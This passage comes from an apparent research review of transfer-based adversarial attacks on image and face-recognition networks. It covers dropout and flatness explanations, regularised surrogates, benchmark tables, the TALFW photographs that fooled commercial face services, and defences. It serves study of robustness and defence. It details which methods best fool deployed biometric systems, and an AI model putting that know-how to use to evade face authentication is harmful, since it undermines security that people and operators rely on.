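Zhao and colleagues connect flatness with ensembles. Shifting a decision boundary by a vector $a$ has the same effect on the image's position relative to the boundary as moving the image by $-a$. Their attack therefore uses a single network and averages gradients over the current image and 14 noisy copies. On six ordinary classifiers, its success rate was on average 4.8 points higher than the best comparable attacks, and the loss around its adversarial examples was flatter than with I-FGSM or input diversity.

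The equivalence is exact only if the whole boundary moves by the same vector. A mask can move different parts of the boundary in different directions, and can produce combinations of activations that no image would produce. The second-order formula suggests that dropout favours flatness with respect to a network's inner activations, but this does not necessarily make the loss flat with respect to the pixels.

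Flatness and interactions both involve curvature, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove in their simplified setting that RAP reduces interactions. The two accounts still differ, because interactions depend on curvature along the perturbation, starting from the original image, whereas flatness concerns how quickly the attack weakens around the final image. In the simplified setting, the loss never curves downwards, so it cannot have the narrow peaks that RAP is supposed to avoid.

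### Experiments that separate the accounts

Testing a single fixed mask can help distinguish the reduced-interaction explanation from the ensemble explanation. The mask removes every pattern that depends on a dropped unit, so it should improve transfer if weaker interactions are enough, whereas an ensemble needs several different networks. One ghost network with a fixed mask transferred worse than its base network, which favours the ensemble explanation. However, the ghost network's lower accuracy may have hidden some benefit, so a fairer test would compare it with an unmasked network of equal accuracy.

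If the Bayesian account is right, the advantage of posterior sampling over arbitrary noise should be greatest when the target has the surrogate's architecture and training data, and should shrink as the two diverge. DFANet improved transfer considerably even when the face networks differed in training data, loss function or architecture, which suggests that dropout does not work mainly by approximating the target's posterior. A direct test would be to apply dropout, Gaussian weight noise and cSGLD to surrogates of equal accuracy, then vary the target's training data.

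BPFA helps to separate the effect of flatness from that of variety. If the aim is to avoid narrow peaks, pushing the activations against the attack should work better than changing them randomly, and BPFA did improve plain FIM more than dropout did. Reversing the push sometimes improved transfer slightly, so variety also seems to contribute.

In targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, combining skip scaling with RAP gained slightly more than the sum of their separate gains. This suggests that random changes and RAP don't merely flatten the same peaks, since combining them would then add little. The gains overlapped more on the other two targets, but those had less room for improvement. The experiment tested skip scaling, so dropout might behave differently.

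A stronger test of dropout would measure pixel interactions and both kinds of flatness on perturbations made with and without masks. The perturbations would need the same budget, the same number of gradient computations and similar losses on the unmasked surrogate. If the masked ones still transferred better among pairs with equal interactions and flatness, neither property could fully explain the improvement. Measuring gradient alignment with known test networks along each attack's path would also show whether averaging over masks brings the surrogate's gradient closer to theirs.

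## Regularisation while the surrogate is being trained

Unlike masks applied during an attack, regularisation during training changes the surrogate's weights, usually to stop the network from fitting its training data too closely. The trained surrogate has one fixed gradient for each image, and the regularisation adds no computation to the attack. An attacker can still combine the surrogate with momentum, input diversity or masks.

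### Smoothness and similarity

New weights can improve transfer by aligning the surrogate's gradient more closely with the target's. They can also make the surrogate smoother, so that its gradient changes more slowly as the image moves. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measure smoothness by the average curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most:

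$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2 J(x,y)\big)\big],$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. A smaller $\sigma$ means a smoother network.

Suppose the surrogate's gradient has length 2 at the original image. If the curvature along the attack's path is 1, moving the image a distance of 3 changes the gradient by 3, enough to reverse it. If the curvature is 0.1, the gradient changes by only 0.3, so any initial alignment with the target's gradient probably lasts for most of the attack.

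Zhang and colleagues adapt an earlier lower bound on the probability that an adversarial example transfers. The bound rises with the surrogate's accuracy, the attack's success on the surrogate, the gradient alignment and the smoothness. Under their approximations, and with an attack that nearly always fools the surrogate, the bound is above zero only if the alignment exceeds 0.5 on every image. This condition is demanding, so the bound is useful mainly as a list of factors that affect transfer.

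Demontis and colleagues found that perturbations made on more strongly regularised models transferred better, which suggests that smoother surrogates are better. Zhang and colleagues agree only in part, because they found that heavy adversarial training makes a network even smoother but also a worse surrogate.

### Slight adversarial training

Adversarial training perturbs each training image to raise the loss as far as a training budget $\epsilon$ allows, and then trains the network on the perturbed image. If the original image lies at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero and the largest possible rise is about

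$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} J(x+\delta,y) - J(x,y) \approx \tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\,\epsilon^2 .$$

Lowering the loss on perturbed images therefore also lowers the curvature, and this pressure grows with the square of the training budget.

Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained surrogates with a range of perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. As the training budget grew, transfer to ordinary networks first improved and then declined. The surrogates' curvature fell steeply at small budgets and then levelled off, while their gradient alignment with the targets fell steadily. They infer that a little adversarial training makes a surrogate much smoother and reduces alignment only slightly, and that further training only reduces alignment. The best training budget varied with the data set and the attack's budget.

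They hypothesise that alignment falls because adversarial training changes the data. Many perturbed images lie away from the region that natural images occupy, so the surrogate learns from a different distribution than a target trained on ordinary photographs. They tested this with other techniques that alter the training data.

### Data augmentation and gradient penalties

Label smoothing moves some of the probability in each training label from the correct class to the others. Mixup blends two images and their labels. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area each image covers. Cutout blanks out a square of the image.

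Gradient penalties leave the data unchanged. The input-gradient penalty adds a multiple of $\|\nabla_x J\|^2$ to the training loss, and the Jacobian penalty does the same with the derivatives of all the logits with respect to the pixels. Another penalty applies to the gradient with respect to the weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) works much like the fine-tuning behind the Bayesian surrogates with Gaussian noise, keeping the loss low under the most harmful small change in the weights:

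$$\min_\theta \max_{\|v\| \le \rho} J_{\theta+v}(x,y).$$

The table gives success rates, in per cent, for untargeted PGD attacks. Each rate is averaged over four ordinary target networks and over surrogates trained from three random seeds. A slash separates a weak setting of an augmentation from a strong one.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10, budget 4 | CIFAR-10, budget 8 | ImageNette, budget 8 |
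|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2 | 81.1 | 27.1 |
| Label smoothing | 34.7 / 33.4 | 50.4 / 52.9 | 11.5 / 8.6 |
| Mixup | 36.1 / 19.1 | 59.9 / 33.5 | 17.5 / 9.9 |
| CutMix | 29.7 / 13.1 | 48.1 / 19.1 | 13.8 / 7.9 |
| Cutout | 52.6 / 37.8 | 80.3 / 65.4 | 26.4 / 23.2 |
| Adversarial training | 57.0 | 86.9 | 58.1 |
| Weight-gradient penalty | 58.6 | 90.5 | 31.4 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 59.5 | 95.0 | 67.9 |
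| Jacobian penalty | 74.2 | 94.1 | 69.8 |
| SAM | 75.9 | 97.1 | 52.1 |
| SAM and input-gradient penalty | 61.7 | 96.7 | 78.1 |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 81.0 | 98.4 | 77.3 |

Label smoothing, a common regulariser, makes the surrogate smoother on both data sets but lowers the success rate on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 from 81.1% to about 50%. In targeted attacks at the same budget, the weak setting lowers it from 46.1% to 11.1%. Greater smoothness therefore does not always make up for lost similarity. All four augmentations reduced gradient alignment, consistent with the hypothesis about altered data, and stronger settings generally reduced it more. The augmentations that gave surrogates the best accuracy on new images also gave the worst transfer, so test accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a surrogate.

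Whether a smoother surrogate works better depends on the attack's budget. Against DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, the surrogate with the input-gradient penalty does worse than the ordinary one at a budget of 4 (63.7% compared with 70.7%) but better at a budget of 8 (96.9% compared with 93.0%). The adversarially trained surrogate also does worse than the ordinary one on this target at a budget of 4. One would expect this if alignment at the original image matters most over short distances and smoothness matters more over long ones.

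SAM smooths the surrogate less than penalties on input gradients do, but it aligns the surrogate more closely with networks trained in many different ways. On CIFAR-10, attacks from a SAM surrogate transfer better than attacks from a surrogate trained with either input penalty, but on ImageNette they transfer worse. Combining SAM with the Jacobian penalty gives better transfer than either alone on both data sets, which fits the view that the two help in different ways. The ranking of the best methods on ImageNette is uncertain because results with the input-gradient penalty varied by more than ten points between seeds on some targets.

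### Dropout, weight decay and early stopping

Label smoothing is the only common regulariser that this comparison tests separately from dropout, weight decay and early stopping, which ends training when performance on held-out data stops improving. The adversarially trained networks in *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) were all trained with weight decay, and the convolutional ones also with early stopping, but the experiments did not vary either. Diverse Parameters Augmentation benefited from networks saved partway through training, but it used them together, so its results don't show whether a single early network is a better surrogate than the final one.

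None of these experiments shows how dropout during training affects transfer. Theory gives only a weak prediction, because the flatness that masks favour in the inner activations need not extend to the pixels. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that penalties on the weights had only a marginal and unstable smoothing effect on the input gradient. Training with dropout throughout the network might be more useful as preparation for masks during the attack, since the network would tolerate higher drop rates. Fine-tuning a surrogate to tolerate Gaussian noise in its weights had a large benefit of this kind, but it is a conjecture that the same would hold for dropout.

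### Robust surrogates on larger sets of networks

Awad and colleagues tested adversarially trained surrogates on ImageNet. They used small versions of four architectures (DenseNet, EfficientNet, MobileNet and ViT), each with ordinary and with adversarial training. The 16 targets were eight larger networks, each also trained both ways. The attack used momentum and averaged gradients over 20 copies of the image at different brightness levels, with a budget of 16.

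In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks on a much larger collection of networks. Their robust surrogates and targets came from RobustBench, a public collection of defended models. For each data set, they chose the least robust, the median and the most robust defended model as surrogates.

The next table gives both sets of results as the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points. The rows for budgets 4 and 8 use the median robust surrogate.

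| Data set and attack budget | Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 (2025) | ordinary | 45.4 | 16.2 |
| ImageNet, 16 (2025) | robust | 51.7 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet, 4 (2026) | ordinary | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, 4 (2026) | robust | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 (2026) | ordinary | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 (2026) | robust | 20.9 | 9.0 |

Both studies find that robust surrogates work better than ordinary ones against robust targets. Against ordinary targets, adversarial training improves the surrogates slightly in the 2025 experiment, but in the 2026 experiment robust surrogates do far less damage than ordinary ones on both data sets.

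The amount of robustness probably explains much of the disagreement. Awad and colleagues trained their surrogates with a budget of 2 and attacked with a budget eight times as large. Fenaux and colleagues attacked with budgets of 4 on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10, the same budgets RobustBench uses to evaluate its models. Their surrogates were therefore much more robust relative to the attack, and the "little robustness" results predict a loss at that level of robustness.

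Results in *Shared Vulnerabilities* support this. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that PGD on a robust Swin transformer fooled ordinary networks on 78.5% of images at a budget of 16. At a budget of 4, PGD on a robust ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on only 5.6%. The surrogates also differ, so the budget may not explain the whole gap. Distortion alone cannot explain the high rate at a budget of 16, because PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 6.2% at the same budget. Perturbations from a robust surrogate may damage the visible object itself, which would confuse almost any classifier.

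The 2025 comparison also has a weakness, because its ordinary networks used pretrained weights from TensorFlow, whereas Awad and colleagues trained the adversarially trained ones themselves. The two groups of surrogates may therefore differ in augmentation and other training choices, some of which affect transfer considerably.

An ordinary surrogate still worked better against some closely related targets. When Awad and colleagues used DenseNet-121 to attack an ordinary DenseNet-201, the target's accuracy fell to 8.5% with the ordinary surrogate and 12.0% with the adversarially trained one. When they used EfficientNet-B0 to attack an ordinary EfficientNet-B7, accuracy fell to 14.4% and 22.9% respectively. They attribute the general advantage of robust surrogates to the features the networks respond to. In their example of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet relied on the head,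 body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Two networks of the same family may also rely on similar textures, which would explain the exceptions.

### Does more robustness make a better surrogate?

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer better from more robust defended surrogates. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong combination of white-box attacks, and drew one surrogate at random from each tenth of the ranking. They used these ten surrogates to attack the other defended models. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5.

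This result does not conflict with the advantage of adversarial training on ImageNet, because all ten surrogates were defended. It is also weak evidence that robustness makes no difference. With ten surrogates, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate relationship. A correlation coefficient would also miss a pattern in which transfer rises and then falls as robustness increases. Zhang and colleagues observed that pattern on ordinary targets, which this experiment did not include.

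Whether the target is defended at all matters more to an attacker. VNI-FGSM, a refinement of MI-FGSM, produced the following error rates (in per cent) on ImageNet with different surrogates.

| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Defended | 34.8 | 36.4 |

Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which attacker and defender choose at the same time. At equilibrium, the attacker uses the defended surrogate about 95% of the time, and the defender uses an ordinary model about 22% of the time to remain unpredictable. Keeping the defence secret helps only a little in this model. A defender who announces the choice in advance loses 0.34 percentage points of accuracy, and the loss is at most 1.04 points across all attacks and both data sets.

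### Transfer within a family of defences

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that defences with the same objective share weaknesses. To test this for classifiers, they replaced the loss gradient at each pixel value with its sign (+1 or −1) where its magnitude exceeded a threshold, and with 0 elsewhere. They compared the resulting maps from pairs of networks using cosine similarity. The similarity was clearly positive for pairs of robust networks, even across architectures, and close to zero when at least one network was ordinary. Adversarial training may move a surrogate's gradient away from those of ordinary networks and towards those of other robust ones, which would explain why the best surrogate depends on how the target was trained.

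Transfer between the robust classifiers was modest in absolute terms. At a budget of 4, PGD examples made on one robust classifier fooled another on an average of 5.8% of images, about the same rate as OPS, the strongest transfer attack tested on ordinary networks. The rate is low largely because the targets are hard to fool. The robust ViT, for instance, failed on 42.0% of images under a white-box attack and on 13.6% under an attack transferred from the robust Swin, about a third as many. The paper's subtitle, "One breach exposes the family", overstates the present danger for these classifiers.

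Relative transfer was higher between image encoders for a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. Perturbations made on the encoder FARE caused errors on 11.6% of questions when the model used a different encoder, SimCLIP, compared with 12.8% for a white-box attack on SimCLIP. Both encoders are robust versions of CLIP. Perturbations made on the original CLIP transferred to neither, so being derived from the same model does not by itself explain the result.

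The largest effect appeared in purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. With a fast diffusion-based purifier as surrogate and a budget of 4, the attack had an average success rate of 80.4% against eight other purifiers, which used filtering, compression or diffusion, and the classifier without a purifier. The choice of surrogate purifier mattered. Against the diffusion purifier DiffPure, the success rate was 63.6% with the diffusion surrogate and 7.4% with a simple averaging filter. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 classifier in every system to isolate the effect of the purifiers. The attacker therefore had the gradients of the target's classifier, and the results do not show how often an attacker with a different classifier would succeed.

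### Retrained surrogates in the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes several attacks that retrain or fine-tune a surrogate. The attack success rates below are percentages, and the average again covers the eight ordinary networks and five defences.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, ordinary ResNet-50 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 38.3 |
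| Dark Surrogate Model | 96.5 | 74.9 | 28.4 | 55.8 | 45.0 | 58.3 |
| LGV | 97.2 | 80.6 | 28.0 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 58.8 |
| Model Alignment | 95.8 | 83.5 | 38.4 | 70.9 | 44.1 | 66.1 |
| Adversarial Weight Tuning | 91.5 | 86.5 | 60.0 | 81.3 | 50.5 | 74.4 |
| DRA | 96.8 | 95.0 | 75.3 | 86.4 | 70.8 | 86.4 |

All five improve greatly on the ordinary surrogate, but they need different amounts of additional training, which the success rates do not reflect. The comparison also lacks a ResNet-50 trained with slight adversarial training or SAM, so it is unclear how much the more elaborate methods improve on these simpler ones.

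Dark Surrogate Model trains a new network to reproduce the class probabilities of an existing one, the teacher, on images mixed with CutMix. This works even though CutMix and label smoothing did harm in the earlier comparison. The difference is probably that the labels here come from the teacher. Label smoothing treats all wrong classes alike, and ordinary CutMix sets the labels only by the proportions of the two images. A teacher's probabilities can reflect that a particular dog looks somewhat like a wolf and nothing like a bus, which may help the surrogate learn features that other networks share.

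Model Alignment targets similarity more directly by fine-tuning the surrogate so that its predictions agree better with those of a second, independently trained network. The attacker needs the second network only for fine-tuning and can then compute the attack on the surrogate alone.

The benchmark lists LGV among attacks on four surrogates, but LGV, like Ghost Networks, probably did not use Inception-v3's gradients, because it scored 80.6% on that network. LGV's extra training at a high learning rate can also undo earlier regularisation. When Fenaux and colleagues started LGV from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, ordinary targets made errors on 95.5% of images, while none of the other eight attacks caused errors on more than 32.8% with the same surrogate. They suspect that LGV had turned the robust network back into a more ordinary one. LGV may therefore weaken a surrogate that regularisation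 had improved, and Zhang and colleagues report that it can reduce transfer from their best networks.

Adversarial Weight Tuning adjusts the surrogate's weights using adversarial examples. It is meant to make the network smoother and to find adversarial examples at flat maxima of the loss, so it combines regularisation of the surrogate with the idea behind RAP. Its largest gains over MI-FGSM are on the networks least like ResNet-50, including an increase from 14.5% to 60.0% on ViT.

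DRA, the distribution-relevant attack, instead ties the surrogate's gradient to the data. A classifier's gradient $\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ shows which pixel changes would make the network more confident in label $y$. DRA fine-tunes the network with the usual classification loss and a second term that measures the distance between this gradient and that of the true distribution of images in the class:

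$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_x \log p_D(x \mid y)\big\|^2 .$$

The gradient of $\log p_D(x \mid y)$ points towards more typical images of class $y$. Suppose a pixel's values in one class follow a bell curve with mean 100 and variance 400. At a value of 120, the gradient is (100 − 120)/400 = −0.05, so lowering the pixel would make the image more typical. An attack on a surrogate with this gradient raises the pixel and moves the image further from its class. That direction depends on the data and not on any one network, so the change is likely to affect other classifiers too. Tramèr's group had already fooled several unrelated models by shifting images of digits along a direction computed from class averages alone.

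Accurate classification does not produce this gradient by itself. By Bayes' rule, even a perfect classifier would have

$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x),$$

where the last term depends on how typical the image is of photographs in general. DRA's second term therefore asks for something that the classification loss does not.

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, but a standard technique called score matching can minimise such a distance using only samples. Under mild conditions, the distance equals, up to a constant,

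$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x J\|^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\nabla_x^2 J)\big],$$

because $J = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The first part is the input-gradient penalty that Zhang and colleagues tested. The second rewards a loss that curves upwards around real images, so that moving away from them in most directions raises it. In this form, DRA shortens the gradient at real images but does not simply flatten the loss, which distinguishes it from methods that aim only for smoothness.

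DRA raises the adversarially trained network's error rate to 70.8%, whereas most of the benchmark's attacks barely raise it above its background level of about 40%. DRA may do better because fine-tuning towards the data distribution gives the surrogate some of the object-level gradients that adversarially trained networks share.

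## Transfer to commercial face services and defended models

An attacker rarely knows the design or training data of a commercial face service, so attacking one is a harder test of transfer than attacking a second laboratory network. In 2020, Zhong and Deng measured how much dropout improved an attack on one service, Face++. They also published a set of altered photographs that other researchers have since used to compare face systems and defences.

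### The Face++ test

Each attack used an ensemble of three ResNet-50 surrogates, trained on the same data set with the softmax, CosFace and ArcFace losses. The baseline attack combined the ensemble with momentum and input diversity, and the second attack added DFANet's dropout masks. For each pair of photographs, Face++ returned a similarity score and the thresholds for three false acceptance rates. The table gives hit rates in per cent, first without dropout and then with it.

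| Surrogates' training data | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | 80.50 / 83.80 | 67.20 / 69.80 | 51.90 / 56.70 |
| VGGFace2 | 86.49 / 88.30 | 76.99 / 80.50 | 67.19 / 71.29 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 83.59 / 88.40 | 76.29 / 81.69 | 68.50 / 73.70 |

Dropout raised the hit rate for all three ensembles by 1.8 to 4.8 points at a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand, though the attack was already strong without it. At the strictest threshold, the choice of training data mattered more than dropout. Training on MS-Celeb-1M instead of WebFace raised the baseline's hit rate by 16.6 points, while dropout added at most 5.2 points.

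The smallest gain, 1.8 points, could be due to chance. Apart from rounding, every rate is a multiple of 0.1%, which suggests that the test used about 1,000 pairs, so the gain would be only about 18 pairs. As in the experiments on laboratory networks, the baseline may also have taken fewer steps than the version with dropout.

### TALFW

The photographs come from LFW, whose standard test consists of 3,000 matching and 3,000 non-matching pairs, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Zhong and Deng used a greedy algorithm to find a small set of images that appeared in as many of the pairs as possible, and altered 4,069 of them. They computed each perturbation on an aligned crop of the face, then mapped it back onto the full photograph so that systems with different cropping rules could use the result. The changes are nearly invisible and do not disrupt face detection. The altered set is called TALFW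 (Transferable Adversarial LFW).

Zhong and Deng submitted each pair once to each of four services, without using the answers to improve the attack. They also tested open-source models. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| System | LFW | TALFW |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.47 | 69.28 |
| Microsoft | 98.12 | 70.93 |
| Baidu | 97.72 | 72.07 |
| Face++ | 96.95 | 73.90 |
| The four services combined | 99.65 | 72.33 |
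| VGGFace2 model | 99.43 | 71.47 |
| Center-loss model | 98.78 | 70.65 |
| ArcFace, ResNet-100 | 99.82 | 63.45 |
| SphereFace | 99.27 | 62.47 |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 99.35 | 50.77 |

Amazon's errors rose from about one pair in 190 on LFW to nearly one in three on TALFW. The four services ranked in exactly the reverse order on TALFW, although four systems are too few to establish that more accurate services are easier to fool. Combining the services improved accuracy on LFW, but on TALFW it did worse than Face++ alone. The services evidently made many of the same mistakes, so an operator would gain little protection by consulting several of them.

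A successful attack can push accuracy below 50%, because it produces wrong answers rather than random ones. *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports an equal error rate of 99.71% for an undefended ArcFace network under a white-box PGD attack on LFW. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of pairs. The transferred perturbations in TALFW fall far short of that result.

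TALFW does not isolate the effect of dropout, because Zhong and Deng also combined several attack methods, used private surrogate models and took further steps to make the changes less visible. A fair test of dropout would need a second set of photographs made the same way but without dropout.

### Later scores on the same photographs

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition*, tested the four services again. Subtracting the equal error rate from 100% gives 68.1% for Amazon, 68.3% for Microsoft, 68.0% for Baidu and 71.7% for Face++. Because TALFW has as many matching as non-matching pairs, these figures are accuracies at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. They are one to four points below the 2020 scores, so the perturbations still worked even though nobody had updated them.

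The damage is clearer at a stricter threshold. When the services accept only one in a thousand non-matching TALFW pairs, they recognise between 2.5% and 5.4% of the matching pairs.

Transformers resist the adversarial photographs in TALFW better than convolutional networks do. In *Face Transformer for Recognition*, Zhong and Deng (2021) trained both kinds of network on the same data. After training on MS-Celeb-1M, a ResNet-100 scored 64.88% on TALFW and four transformers scored between 70.13% and 74.87%, while all five scored about 99.8% on the ordinary photographs in LFW. After training on the much smaller WebFace, the ResNet-100 scored 53.17% on TALFW and two transformers scored 83.05% and 84.00%. Those two transformers were less accurate on LFW, at about 97.4% compared with 99.55% for the ResNet-100.

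Zhong and Deng attribute the transformers' advantage to the convolutional surrogates used to generate TALFW and do not claim that transformers are inherently robust. The same gap between architectures appears in the ImageNet benchmark, where perturbations generated on a ResNet-50 fooled ViT least often. An attacker using a transformer surrogate might well remove much of the advantage.

*Fast and Interpretable Face Identification for Out-Of-Distribution Data Using Vision Transformers* (2023) reports a much higher accuracy on a different task, with the correct person as the top search result for 94.03% of TALFW queries. The task is identification, which means finding the right person in a gallery, so chance is not 50% as it is when judging a single pair. The paper also describes all 13,233 photographs as perturbed, whereas the original work altered 4,069. If the queries covered the whole collection,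 about 69% of them were unaltered.

There appears to be no published TALFW test of the four services from 2025 or 2026, and their current versions may behave quite differently. A good score today would be limited evidence of security, because TALFW is a fixed public collection and a system can learn to handle its photographs but remain vulnerable to new ones.

### Defences on TALFW

Zhong and Deng also tested four defences on a ResNet-50 trained on MS-Celeb-1M with the ArcFace loss. They chose settings that kept LFW accuracy above 99%, because a defence can gain robustness by discarding information that recognition needs.

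| Defence | LFW | TALFW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.78 | 54.15 |
| Selective dropout | 99.52 | 72.77 |
| JPEG compression, quality 20 of 100 | 99.55 | 73.93 |
| Gaussian blur | 99.57 | 77.95 |
| Adversarial training | 99.62 | 82.17 |

Blurring recovers about half of the accuracy lost to the attack, without any retraining. Adversarial training recovers about 61%, but the network still misjudges more than one pair in six. The attacker did not prepare for any particular defence, and one who expected blurring could include it in the surrogate and look for a perturbation that survives it.

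Adversarial training gave almost no benefit in later tests. Ren and colleagues obtained 57.8% with adversarial training and 57.5% for an undefended ArcFace network. In 2024, *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* reported equal error rates on TALFW of 39.2% to 40.3% for three methods based on adversarial training and 39.7% for no defence.

Differences in the training examples may explain the disagreement. Zhong and Deng trained their network on FIM examples, which attack the embedding much as TALFW does. Ren and colleagues used a different iterative method, based on FGSM. The 2024 paper suggests instead that adversarial training concentrates on the newest examples and the network loses its resistance to earlier ones, but its TALFW comparison does not test this.

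Adversarial training did help against other transferred attacks on faces. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024), which introduced Diverse Parameters Augmentation, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same target models, using IR152 as the surrogate and photographs from CelebA-HQ. The table gives hit rates in per cent, first for the ordinary version and then for the adversarially trained one.

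| Attack | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIM | 39.2 / 12.1 | 14.1 / 4.3 | 12.6 / 4.9 |
| FIM with dropout | 61.2 / 17.0 | 21.5 / 5.7 | 22.4 / 7.9 |
| FIM with input diversity | 57.6 / 20.5 | 27.6 / 8.5 | 27.0 / 10.8 |
| Diverse Parameters Augmentation | 98.0 / 61.5 | 82.4 / 27.6 | 95.1 / 52.8 |

Adversarial training cut the success of the dropout attack by roughly two thirds or more, but dropout still improved on plain FIM against every defended target. The strongest attack succeeded on more than half of the pairs for two of the three defended networks. A defence that looks adequate against FIM can therefore fail against a better attack from the same surrogate architecture.

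Another option is to clean the photograph before recognition. Ren and colleagues represent a face as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, and a network selects which patterns to keep for each photograph. Rebuilding the image from those patterns removes much of the perturbation. The defence needs no adversarial examples for training and works in front of a service whose internals are unknown. It raised the accuracy of the four services on TALFW to between 89.1% and 94.2%. At the strict threshold of one false acceptance in a thousand, the services recognised 40% to 69% of matching pairs, a large improvement but still poor for a working service.

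The cleaning also makes recognition less accurate on ordinary photographs, raising an ArcFace network's equal error rate on LFW from 0.44% to 1.95%. PGD aimed at the recognition network alone produced an equal error rate of 29.8% on the defended system. An attacker who knows about the defence can target it and the network together, which raised the rate to 63.3%, and to 88.4% when the attack ran for 100 steps.

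### Adversarial training when attacker and defender differ

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, a benchmark from January 2026, examines mismatches between attacker and defender for deepfake detectors, which separate real faces from manipulated ones. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors on FaceForensics++ and attacked them, under a perturbation budget of 9, with FGSM, PGD and FPBA, which also works on an image's frequencies. For adversarial training, they replaced 20% of the training images with adversarial examples made either on the detector's own architecture or on several architectures.

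The test images came from FaceForensics++ or from Celeb-DF-V2, which contains a different kind of face swap. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over detectors and attacks. "Same" and "other" indicate whether the surrogate has the same architecture as the target.

| Adversarial examples in training | Familiar data, same | Familiar data, other | New data, same | New data, other |
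|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD, own architecture | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| PGD, several architectures | 16.1 | 14.4 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| FPBA, several architectures | 32.2 | 25.9 | 49.5 | 48.9 |
| All three attacks, own architecture | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three attacks, all architectures | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

On familiar data, adversarial training greatly reduces transfer. Training on examples from several architectures helps most when the attacker's architecture differs from the defender's. In that case, with all three attacks in training, adding examples from the other architectures lowers the attack success rate from 20.1% to 6.2%. Protection is weaker against an unfamiliar attack, and detectors trained on two of the attacks and tested on the third failed on 39% to 40% of examples from another architecture.

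Most of the gain disappears on new data. Several kinds of adversarial training even raise the success rate, and FPBA examples from several architectures lower it by only 3.5 to 6.9 points. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors overfit to the perturbations in their training data.

The benchmark describes the new-data columns as cases where attacker and defender have different data, but all surrogates and targets were trained on FaceForensics++, and only the test images changed. The columns therefore measure how well robustness carries over to unfamiliar images, not how much an attacker loses by training a surrogate on other data. The success rate also counts every attacked image that the detector gets wrong, and detectors were much less reliable on Celeb-DF-V2 even without an attack. Because the task has only two classes, rates near 50% may include many errors that the attack did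 not cause.

The surrogates were also ordinary detectors, even in the columns headed "same", so the 1.1% measures transfer from an ordinary detector to the defended one, not a white-box attack on the defended detector. On ImageNet, adversarial examples made on adversarially trained surrogates transferred better to adversarially trained targets, so an attacker who expected this defence could probably succeed more often than the table shows.

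### Dropout as a defence

Selective dropout, which Goswami and colleagues introduced in 2019, switches off the parts of a network that perturbations affect most. In the TALFW test, Zhong and Deng applied it to the top four layers and removed the 5% of filters most affected. DFANet's masks are random, but selective dropout chooses filters by measuring how much perturbations affect them, so the same photograph always gives the same embedding. An attacker who knows which filters were removed can therefore compute gradients through the reduced network.

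A defender could also leave dropout on in the target. The random masks would make the target's gradients noisy, which hinders an attacker who computes the perturbation on the target itself. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a surrogate, so the masks can only affect it by changing how the target responds to the finished image.

Suppose a face system accepts distances below 1.10, and random masks make each measured distance vary normally with a standard deviation of 0.05. An altered photograph with an average distance of 1.05 passes on about 84% of attempts instead of always. Another with an average of 1.15 passes on about 16% instead of never. If the test set contains equal numbers of both, the average pass rate is 50% with or without the masks. In a real network, masking may also shift the average distance in either direction, and it will cause the system to reject some genuine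 users at random.

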